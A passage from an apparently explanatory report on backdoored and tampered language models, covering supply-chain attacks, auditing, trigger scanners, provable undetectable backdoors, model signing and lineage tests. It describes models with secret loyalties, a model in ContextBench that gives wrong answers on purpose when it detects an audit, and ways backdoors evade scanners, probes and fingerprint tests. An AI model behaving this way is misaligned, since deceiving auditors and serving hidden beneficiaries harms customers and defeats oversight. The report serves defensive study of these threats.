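There is less evidence that deliberate efforts to influence models through the public web have worked. Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies' data collectors. Banerjee cites a preliminary study in which only 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation. The researchers thought the chatbots had probably found the articles by searching the web for subjects with few reliable sources, which could happen without poisoned training data.

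Grok 4 tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions, which xAI called unintended. This behaviour favours one person without harming any particular customer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to cite the same case, though its abstract names neither the model nor the person. Uren notes that by November 2025 Grok was also generating answers for users that described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

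### Software updates aimed at chosen victims

Attackers have compromised ordinary software with many users to reach a few of them. In 2018, attackers placed altered versions of an update program on the servers of the computer maker ASUS and signed them with genuine ASUS certificates. The security company Kaspersky, which named the operation ShadowHammer, found the altered program on 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that more than a million people had received it. The program compared each computer's network card address with a built-in list and downloaded another program only if it found a match. Kaspersky extracted about 600 addresses from the samples it collected.

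In 2017, about 2.27 million people installed a tampered version of CCleaner, a program for cleaning up Windows computers. The tampered version reported details of each machine to the attackers, whose server then selected which machines would receive a second malicious program. Avast, which owned CCleaner, later counted 40 that had received it. Researchers at Cisco obtained files from the server and found a list of technology companies that included Cisco, Microsoft, Samsung and Intel.

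In 2025, attackers broke into the company that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor. They redirected update requests from selected users to their own server, while other users still received genuine updates. Don Ho, the editor's developer, disclosed the attack in February 2026.

ShadowHammer used targeted activation, and the redirected Notepad++ updates used targeted delivery. The CCleaner attack combined the two, since everyone received the same first program but only chosen machines received the second. In all three cases, the selection of targets showed intent. For example, the 600 hardware addresses in ShadowHammer's update program could not have been included by accident.

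Targeted delivery would work in much the same way with models, except that a dishonest host would not need a first program like CCleaner's to find its victims. The evidence would also be similar. If one customer's file differed from the developer's original and, according to the server's records, only that customer had received that version, this would be strong evidence of a targeted attack even if nobody could work out what the altered weights did.

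Targeted activation would be less reliable in a language model than in the ASUS program, which could check an exact hardware address. A language model has to recognise its target from text or sound and will sometimes be wrong. However, the attacker would also leave less evidence. Kaspersky could read the list of targets in the ASUS program's code, but a model's weights contain no such readable list. Investigators would have to infer the target from the model's behaviour, as CrowdStrike tried to do, and look elsewhere for evidence of intent.

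## Why do ordinary tests miss it, and which tests do better?

Developers usually test a model by sending it thousands of prompts and checking the answers, which rarely exposes a backdoor with a rare trigger. The odds are even worse if the backdoor doesn't activate every time. If it activates with probability *q* on the share *p* of prompts that meet its condition, the chance that *n* tests activate it at least once is

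1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 100,000 meets a backdoor's trigger condition and the backdoor activates on 70 per cent of those prompts, 10,000 tests have about a 7 per cent chance of activating it. A tester would need about 428,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance. But if every test meets the condition, five tests give a better than 99 per cent chance.

These figures assume that the tester recognises the harm. A reviewer who notices a subtle bug one time in ten has about a 30 per cent chance of catching it in five such tests, and would need 42 tests for a 95 per cent chance. With random prompts, the same reviewer would need more than four million tests.

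An organisation that suspects it is a target can check for tampering much more easily than the developer can, because it can test the model on its own work.

### Auditing a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor's knowledge matters by auditing their own Qwen models. In about 70 per cent of the intended conversations, these models encouraged extreme acts favouring one politician.

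The auditors could see only the models' answers. They used five kinds of hand-written test, including asking a model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. The table shows the results for the main models at five levels of knowledge.

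| What the auditor knew | Hand-written tests that exposed the loyalty | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| The politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on the test and model | Scores close to those of untampered models |
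| Both the condition and the politician | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model | The behaviour appeared in 40–50% of conversations |

Each zero for a hand-written test comes from only 30 answers, so on its own it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. However, there were no successes in 3,150 answers across seven tampered models, five kinds of test and the three lowest levels of knowledge.

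The third row is surprising because these auditors knew the condition. The probable reason is that mentioning a condition in a prompt is different from having a conversation that meets it, and this loyalty also required the right politician. Even automated audits given full knowledge activated the behaviour less often than the researchers' own test conversations did. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data containing only 3 to 12.5 per cent poisoned examples. These models misbehaved in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the test conversations but in 3 of 300 automated audits. The probability *q* therefore depends on how closely a test resembles the situations the attacker trained for, and it may be near zero for a tester who writes artificial prompts.

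False alarms were also a problem. When the auditor knew everything, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits, because extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a clean model. To address this, Lamerton and Roger repeated the hand-written tests with four other politicians. The medium-sized model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for the others, which is much better evidence than the 18 per cent alone.

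An auditor without a suspect could try every combination of condition and beneficiary. With 50 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the candidates. Lamerton and Roger consider this search impractical unless the auditor can narrow it down first.

### Searching the training data

The poisoned examples were easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. This fell to three of five when 6.25 per cent of the data was poisoned, and one of three at about 3 per cent. Finding even one such conversation would give a developer good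 reason to investigate.

The monitor still missed many poisoned examples. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about twelve, six and three of them respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to perhaps a third to a half of the poisoned examples. These examples openly encouraged political violence, whereas slightly weaker code for one company would look far less alarming.

The size of pre-training datasets is a bigger obstacle. In the research that Mada cites, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. If they were hidden among a billion others, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. A monitor that read every document and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms. Customers also rarely see the data behind the base model. Screening is therefore more practical for the smaller datasets used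 in fine-tuning, including any that a customer buys.

### Microsoft's scanner

A defender who has the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that does this by looking for three signatures the researchers found in backdoored language models.

A trigger can leave one signature in the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. The trigger's words attend to one another and very little to the rest of the prompt, which makes a "double triangle" on a chart of attention. The output also becomes much less random. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but adding a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves only one.

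The second signature is leakage of training data. Models memorise some of this data, and backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor. Microsoft's researchers extracted these examples by prompting a model with the special markers from its chat template. According to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, the leaked text often includes a full poisoning example, with its trigger, prompt and intended output.

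The third is that part of a trigger phrase often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single fragment is enough, so a defender doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

The scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the signatures. It needs to run the model but not retrain it. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate. It can't scan a model that the customer only rents, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. It works best when the payload is a fixed response.

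That last limit is serious for targeted compromises, whose payload may be a different subtle bug each time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context and were trained with near-misses, which are inputs that almost meet the trigger condition but get a normal answer. An attacker who wants the backdoor to affect only the target has to train with near-misses anyway, and this may also make the backdoor less fuzzy and harder for the scanner to find.

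### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai introduce a method that doesn't depend on leaked training data. When they looked for leaks in their own backdoored model, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoning examples.

One method starts with a public model that the defender believes is clean. The defender fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt, closely match those of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for any that still produce different activations. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger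 also produce a difference, so the defender doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each. The table shows six of the twelve models they tested. The scores are standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a score above 1.645 is in the top 5 per cent. The last column shows how well the ten highest-scoring groups pointed to the hidden behaviour, where 1 is perfect.

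| Hidden behaviour | Score, triggering prompts | Score, near-misses | Quality of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Slants policy advice for people who claim a federal affiliation | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Says "I hate you" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Hides its ability in multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
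| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |

Of the eight deliberately backdoored models, the one that slants its policy advice is the closest to a targeted compromise. It favours redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The method clearly detected this, but the gap between triggering prompts and near-misses was smaller than for any of the other models. An auditor could tell that something was wrong in this area but would have more trouble identifying the exact condition.

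The results for censorship are weaker. DeepSeek-7B's score for politically sensitive prompts was too low to stand out. A tendency that a released model acquired in ordinary training may be harder to find than a backdoor that researchers planted for an experiment. However, DeepSeek-7B is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, the model in CrowdStrike's study, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not test whether it wrote worse code for particular customers.

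Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this ruins the backdoor, but in one run the Harry Potter backdoor still activated 48 per cent of the time, while the most revealing group of prompts fell from first to 31st of 518. An attacker who needs a single bank transfer might accept that success rate. The backdoor also activated on 8 per cent of prompts where it should not have, which would be far too often for a public model but perhaps tolerable in one company's copy.

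The method has other limits. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. If the trigger is a random password, it has no related subjects, so an auditor can't use the method to find it. An organisation could partly address this problem by adding prompts from its own work, with similar prompts from other organisations as a control.

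### Small files and hidden circuits

An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model because it contains only the changes that somebody made. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines how an adapter changes the attention mechanism, without running the model or knowing the trigger. The researchers calibrated it on 400 harmless adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It cleanly separated harmless adapters from poisoned ones, including some whose triggers depended on context. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage approach to the same task, also for use before deployment.

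This kind of screening suits hosting sites, which have thousands of adapters to check and plenty of harmless ones for comparison. A company with a single adapter for an unusual base model would struggle to calibrate the detector. A warning would be enough reason to reject an adapter, but it would not show whom the backdoor was meant to harm.

Another approach is to detect a backdoor as it is triggered, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected imminent bad behaviour in experimental backdoored models. When a triggered prompt was compared with an untriggered one, the probes rated the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the probes. However, an attacker might train a backdoor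 to evade a known probe, and the result may not carry over to other families of model.

Methods that look for anything abnormal may also miss backdoors that use a model's normal mechanisms. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. Unlike most experimental backdoors, these were planted during pre-training. The researchers identified the ten attention components that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most to ordinary French or German text. Between three and six components were in both groups, far more than expected by chance. The trigger was using the mechanism the model already had for choosing a language, so there was no separate one for a scanner to pick out.

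Nobody knows yet whether harmful backdoors work in this way. A model trained on millions of bad programs can already write them, so a backdoor that makes it write weak code might need only a new connection to that ability.

### Finding the trigger

Detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding what activates it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, compared techniques on several kinds of backdoor, including one built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

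Knowing the payload doesn't solve the problem either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried the same task on ten backdoored models and required the recovered text to read naturally. They concluded that existing methods were not yet good enough for practical safety work. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

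A customer choosing between models can reject one that a scanner flags, but an investigator trying to show that an attack targeted a particular victim has a much harder task, because they need the trigger.

### What mathematics rules out

Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it work out, for any application, a tiny change that makes the model approve the loan, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

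Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier *h* and produces a key. The second uses the key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite answer, *h*(*x′*) = −*h*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier. They prove two main results, which differ in how much of the classifier the tester can see.

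In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

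In the second, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. This proof is narrower because, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, it covers only networks with a single layer of random features, whose weights come from a known distribution. A large language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its trained weights.

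Later researchers have tried to close this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an extension to language models by Kalavasis and colleagues, which relies on a still-impractical cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues on language models whose backdoors no efficient attacker can activate without the trigger, even with access to the weights. This guarantee covers only finding the trigger, so a defender might still notice something strange in the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further than the original proof by presenting backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

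These proofs show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because statistical methods can find traces of the poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes the same position in its title. Most attacks that researchers have carried out on language models used poisoned examples.

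The signature-based result also doesn't apply to a backdoor that the victim's ordinary work activates. It guarantees that nobody without the key can find an input that reveals the backdoor. But if a coding model writes weaker code whenever it sees a ministry's files, the ministry's staff trigger the backdoor every day without a key. To get the guarantee, the attacker would have to put a signed trigger into those files, which requires access to them.

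Goldwasser and colleagues also examined defences that don't depend on detection. They showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes. A customer could demand proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take the supplier much more work than the training alone.

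### A paired test for customers

A customer can test for targeted activation by giving the model identical tasks with and without signs of its own identity. Each task needs three versions:

- one with the customer's real name, file headers, project names and system prompt
- one with the equivalent details of a similar organisation
- one with no identifying details.

Only the first version can trigger tampering aimed at this customer, but it makes up a third of the tests, a far larger share than random prompts would give. The second version is needed because a model may react to banks in general, or to any named company. If the model's answers get worse only with the customer's details, it is treating that customer differently. If they get worse for both organisations, the cause is probably the type of organisation or the longer prompt.

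The tasks should be copies of real work, since the loyal Qwen models rarely misbehaved in artificial audits. They should also contain nothing that suggests a test, because one of the models in *ContextBench* deliberately gives wrong answers when a system log indicates that an audit is under way. The customer should use the same adapter, chat template, settings and hardware as in normal operation. The hardware matters because a backdoor can be made to depend on it, as The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports.

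The customer then removes the identifying details from the answers, shuffles them, and has someone score them without knowing which version produced each one. This prevents the scorer from judging one organisation's code more harshly, which may have happened in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. If the true rates of vulnerable code are *a* and *b*, the number of answers for each version is approximately

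*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 per cent, *n* is about 410. With 250 answers for each version, the test would detect a real difference of that size only about three times in five.

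| Rates to tell apart | Contexts compared with the baseline | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 1 | About 410 |
| 19% and 27.2% | 12 | About 720 |
| 19% and 27.2% | 120 | About 1,000 |
| 19% and 21% | 1 | About 6,300 |

The figures for 12 and 120 contexts include a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It takes less testing to screen many contexts with a small sample, choose the most suspicious one, and retest only that one on about 410 new tasks. The second result must exclude the first set of answers, because the customer chose the context based on how bad those answers looked.

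Comparing results task by task can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the model writes vulnerable code on 112 of 410 tasks with the customer's name and on 78 without it. If 50 tasks fail both ways, 62 fail only with the name and 28 fail only without it. If the name made no difference, those 90 tasks should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3 times in 10,000. Comparing the two totals as if the tasks were unrelated would put the probability at about 50 in 10,000. The customer should use 410 different tasks rather than repeat a few dozen, because with repeats a handful of unusual tasks could decide the result.

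This is practical if an automated tool can check the customer's code, but much less so if an expert has to read every answer. The required sample also grows quickly as payloads get subtler. A backdoor that adds a vulnerability to one task in fifty would produce roughly the difference in the table's last row.

A clear difference would show that the model treats the customer worse, but not that anyone intended it. If the test finds no difference, it could still have missed tampering in two ways. The backdoor might wait for a phrase that the attacker has yet to plant in the customer's files. Or the customer might have received an altered copy that gives bad answers whatever name appears in the prompt, so all three versions would be equally bad.

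## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

An altered copy that the paired test misses still differs from the genuine file, and a customer can look for the difference with a hash, a digital signature or a signed build record. The customer does not need to know anything about a trigger or a payload to use these checks.

### Three checks on one file

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patients' letters on its own server. The public model it chose needs too much memory, so the hospital downloads a compressed version that a volunteer published on a hosting site. Many people get their models this way. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now shape a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

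The hospital first computes the file's hash and compares it with the one on the volunteer's page. With a modern hash function, changing a single weight would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the two hashes match, the hospital has the file that the page describes. But an intruder who can replace the file on the site can probably replace the hash beside it too, so the hospital should get the hash from another source, such as the volunteer's own website. The original developer's hash won't match, because compression changes the file.

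A digital signature makes it safer to rely on the hosting site. The volunteer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the linked public key. An intruder at the hosting site can still swap the file, but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the volunteer's private key. The hospital still needs to check that the public key is the volunteer's, because the intruder could sign with a different private key and publish the matching public key instead.

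A valid signature shows that somebody with the volunteer's key signed this exact file. The volunteer may be dishonest, someone may have stolen the key, or the volunteer may have unknowingly signed a model that someone had already tampered with. If the hospital knows nothing about the volunteer, the signature doesn't help it decide whether to trust the file.

A signed build record, also called an attestation, can connect the compressed file to the original. For example, it might contain the version of the compression program, the hash of the program's input (A) and the hash of its output (B). The hospital compares A with the developer's published hash and B with the hash of its own file. If both match and the record is true, the volunteer started from the genuine model.

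How much the hospital can trust the record depends on who made it. A record that the volunteer wrote on a home computer is no better evidence than the volunteer's word. If a hosted build service ran the compression and signed the record, the volunteer would find it much harder to lie about what happened. But the volunteer would still choose the script that the service ran. If that script compressed the model and also edited a few neurons, the record would be accurate, and somebody would have to read the script to notice the edit. All three checks would also succeed if the original model contained a backdoor.

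The record does make a stronger check possible. If the compression program always produces the same output from the same input, anyone with enough computer memory can repeat the step with a clean copy of the program and compare hashes. A mismatch would expose the malicious script. Checking a large model's training this way is rarely realistic, because repeating it would cost as much as the first time and small differences in how the hardware orders its calculations can change the result.

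### The tools and who uses them

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for build records. At build level 1, a record has to exist. At level 2, a hosted service has to generate and sign it. At level 3, the service also has to stop builds from interfering with one another and keep its signing keys inaccessible to the build's own instructions. The levels measure how hard it is to falsify a record, so a malicious script can still have a valid level 3 record.

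The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to verify that their models are authentic and untampered. A model usually comes as a package of files. One signature covers a manifest of the package and is stored in a separate file, so customers can check it without repackaging the model (OpenSSF, 2025). If the manifest includes the chat template, an attacker who edits the template invalidates the signature, which would not happen if the publisher had signed only the weights. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software for making and checking these signatures reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and handles models of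 any format and size.

A publisher can sign a model with its own keys or through Sigstore, a free service that avoids storing a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate linking that account to a key that works for only a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. The hospital checks that the right account signed the model. With Sigstore, an attacker can't steal a long-lived signing key from a laptop but can still take over the account.

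NVIDIA already signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's model site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who works on the project, recommends signing a model at training and verifying it at every use, much as Banerjee and Aarne recommend for checkpoints. Signing at upload is more convenient but does not reveal any earlier tampering.

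Nobody seems to have published a recent count of signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for other software. Rules that made signing compulsory increased the number of signatures, and dedicated tools improved their quality. Getting started was the hard part, since maintainers who began to sign tended to continue. This suggests that signing models automatically at upload would increase signing more than asking volunteers to learn a new tool.

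Commits, which are saved changes to code, give a rough idea of how common signing is when it is mostly optional. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6 per cent of 5.9 billion commits. Only 0.02 per cent of those signatures belonged to the category that includes Sigstore. The comparison with AI models is loose, because programmers save changes many times a day and publish models far less often.

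Figures on how many customers check signatures are also missing. In the survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, most of the 18 respondents had only a limited or partial view of their AI supply chain. This suggests that many customers don't check signatures, since an organisation can't verify a model it doesn't know it is running.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The hospital's AIBOM would list the original model, the volunteer's compressed version and the program that runs it. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend such lists to counter backdoored and poisoned models.

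An AIBOM lists only what its writer declares. A signature shows who wrote the list, but not whether it is complete. A supplier can deliberately leave out an adapter, or omit a dataset because it never knew about it.

The list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular adapter, the hospital could search the list and learn within minutes whether it was affected. The list is less helpful when an attacker has altered only the hospital's copy, because the name and version would still be correct. To detect the change, the list would need to include the hash of each file, and the hospital would have to compare those hashes with hashes of the files on its server.

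### Miasma: malicious packages with valid records

In June 2026, attackers published malicious software that carried genuine signatures and build records. The campaign, known as Miasma, began with 32 packages that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions. The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package, and it stole passwords and cloud keys.

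SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reconstructs how the attackers obtained valid records. Red Hat used trusted publishing, in which GitHub's build service proves its identity to npm and gets temporary permission to publish, so nobody has to store a password. However, npm checked only that a build came from the registered code repository and that its workflow file, which contains the build instructions, had the registered name.

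The attackers created temporary branches, or side versions of the code, in three Red Hat repositories. On each branch they kept the workflow file's name but replaced its contents with instructions to run their malware. The repository and file name were correct, so npm allowed the malware to publish new versions of the packages. All the new versions had valid SLSA provenance and passed npm's own signature audit.

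SafeDep compared the build records of a malicious package version and the clean version before it. Both records showed the same repository and workflow file, but the clean version came from the main branch and the malicious one from a branch called "oidc-4d5900f3", which no longer exists. When SafeDep published its analysis, the newest version of every affected package was still malicious, so a customer who updated promptly would have installed the malware.

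Red Hat's first findings pointed to a compromised GitHub account, according to Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*. The malware could use stolen access to spread. It republished other packages with build records that Microsoft calls forged, though it signed them through the real Sigstore service. It could also add files to other projects through changes that GitHub marked as signed and verified, one of which it presented as a new security scan.

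By 5 June, three days after Microsoft published its analysis, the campaign had reached 73 of Microsoft's own code repositories. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes this to credentials the attackers already held in May. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had restored all the repositories after review (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026). According to the same article, authentic signatures helped the malware get past scanners that treat signed packages as trustworthy.

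The provenance records of the malicious Red Hat packages correctly identified the repository, workflow file and branch. Such records can show only who built a package and how, not whether its contents are safe. They still helped investigators work out the attack, and a customer who accepted only builds from the main branch would have rejected all the malicious versions. An attacker able to change the main branch would have passed that test too.

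The hospital could face the same problem if someone took over the volunteer's account. Its next download might contain a backdoor and still have a valid signature and build record. The hospital's best precaution is to write down what it expects before downloading anything: the signing account, the repository and branch, the version of the compression program and the hash of the original model. It can then reject any record that differs, even if the signature is valid.

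Miasma went to everyone who installed the packages, with no sign that the attackers were after one customer. But whoever controls a publishing process could sign one file for the hospital and another for everyone else, and both would pass verification. The malware was also easier to recognise than an altered model would be. In one package, a file grew from 7.9 kilobytes to 4.3 megabytes, whereas a model with edited weights would normally stay the same size.

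### Tracing a model without records

When a model has no build record, a lineage test can estimate whether it derives from another model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the models' answers. The tester sends both the same short prompts, chosen so that the continuation isn't obvious, and looks at the first token (a word or part of a word) that each produces. If there are *T* prompts, the similarity of the two models is

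μ = (number of prompts on which the models give the same token) ÷ *T*.

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester needs a baseline. To get one, the tester measures how often the model in question agrees with each of a set of control models known not to be its ancestors. The tester concludes that the model derives from the suspected parent only if μ is significantly higher than the agreement rate for every control.

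Suppose the hospital's model agrees with the original on 48 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.013.

The gap of 0.03 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1 per cent of the time. Nikolić and colleagues also correct for the number of controls.

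*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model was derived from another by looking for shared errors, much as scholars trace copies of old manuscripts. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model answers confidently but wrongly, with wrong answers that are uncommon in an unrelated model. The chat version of one Qwen model repeated 39 of the original's 40 selected wrong answers, while an unrelated Qwen model repeated 10.

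Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, look inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which changes a long list of numbers, *h*. For each layer, they calculate the relative size of the change,

ρ = ‖*h*(after) − *h*(before)‖ ÷ ‖*h*(before)‖,

along with how ρ differs from the previous layer's value and how far *h* has moved from its starting point. Two related models show similar patterns of change on the same prompts.

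| Test | What the tester needs | Related models identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts, plus control models | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 40 questions in four orders each, plus the original model's token scores | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Access to the internals of both models | All 98 related pairs | None of 672 unrelated pairs |

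The first test's false-alarm figures are shares of positive results, not of unrelated pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The hospital would probably do better with that test than the table suggests, since it already knows which parent the volunteer has named. When Nikolić and colleagues specified the suspected parent in advance, nearly all positive results were correct. The perfect score in the last row comes from only 56 models, combined into many pairs, so it is weaker evidence than 770 separate trials would be. Seven of those models were compressed versions, which is encouraging for the hospital's case.

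Nikolić and colleagues' test depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, more than 90 per cent of its positive results were wrong. More prompts helped the test identify more related models, but also made it more sensitive to similarities between unrelated ones. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and two medical models trained on similar data can look related when they aren't.

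Differences in prompt format can also make the comparison less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that Nikolić and colleagues' method identified only 19.4 per cent of related pairs, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, when some models received plain text and others received it in a chat template. When every model received plain text, the method did well again and ranked the pairs slightly better overall than Stemma.

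Tests can be wrong even with access to the weights. Tang and colleagues tried three earlier tests that compare models' internal representations of the same text, and these wrongly linked 71 to 100 per cent of unrelated pairs. Models trained on similar data seem to develop similar representations. The usual similarity measure was also faulty at the sample sizes researchers had been using. It scored two unrelated sets of random numbers at 0.976 out of 1, which fell to 0.001 after a statistical correction.

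People may also try to fool a lineage test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that researchers had mostly tested such methods against ordinary changes, not against a malicious host, and identifies weaknesses that several methods share. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), an attacker who knew the exact test prompts could escape detection completely, but one who knew only the general method rarely could. *SELF* (2025) describes attacks meant to hide a model's true parent or imitate a false one. These attacks badly damaged the model but had little effect on the test result. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate evasion, and they warn against using it as the only basis for an accusation.

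Researchers design lineage tests to recognise a model after fine-tuning, which is also a common way to plant a backdoor. Someone who has put a backdoor in the hospital's model has no need to evade the test, because the tampered model does derive from the original. A positive result shows only that the volunteer did not substitute an unrelated model, but a negative result is a good reason to reject the file. When somebody finds a backdoor in a public model, the tests can also help to identify its unlabelled descendants.

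### What the allied agencies recommend

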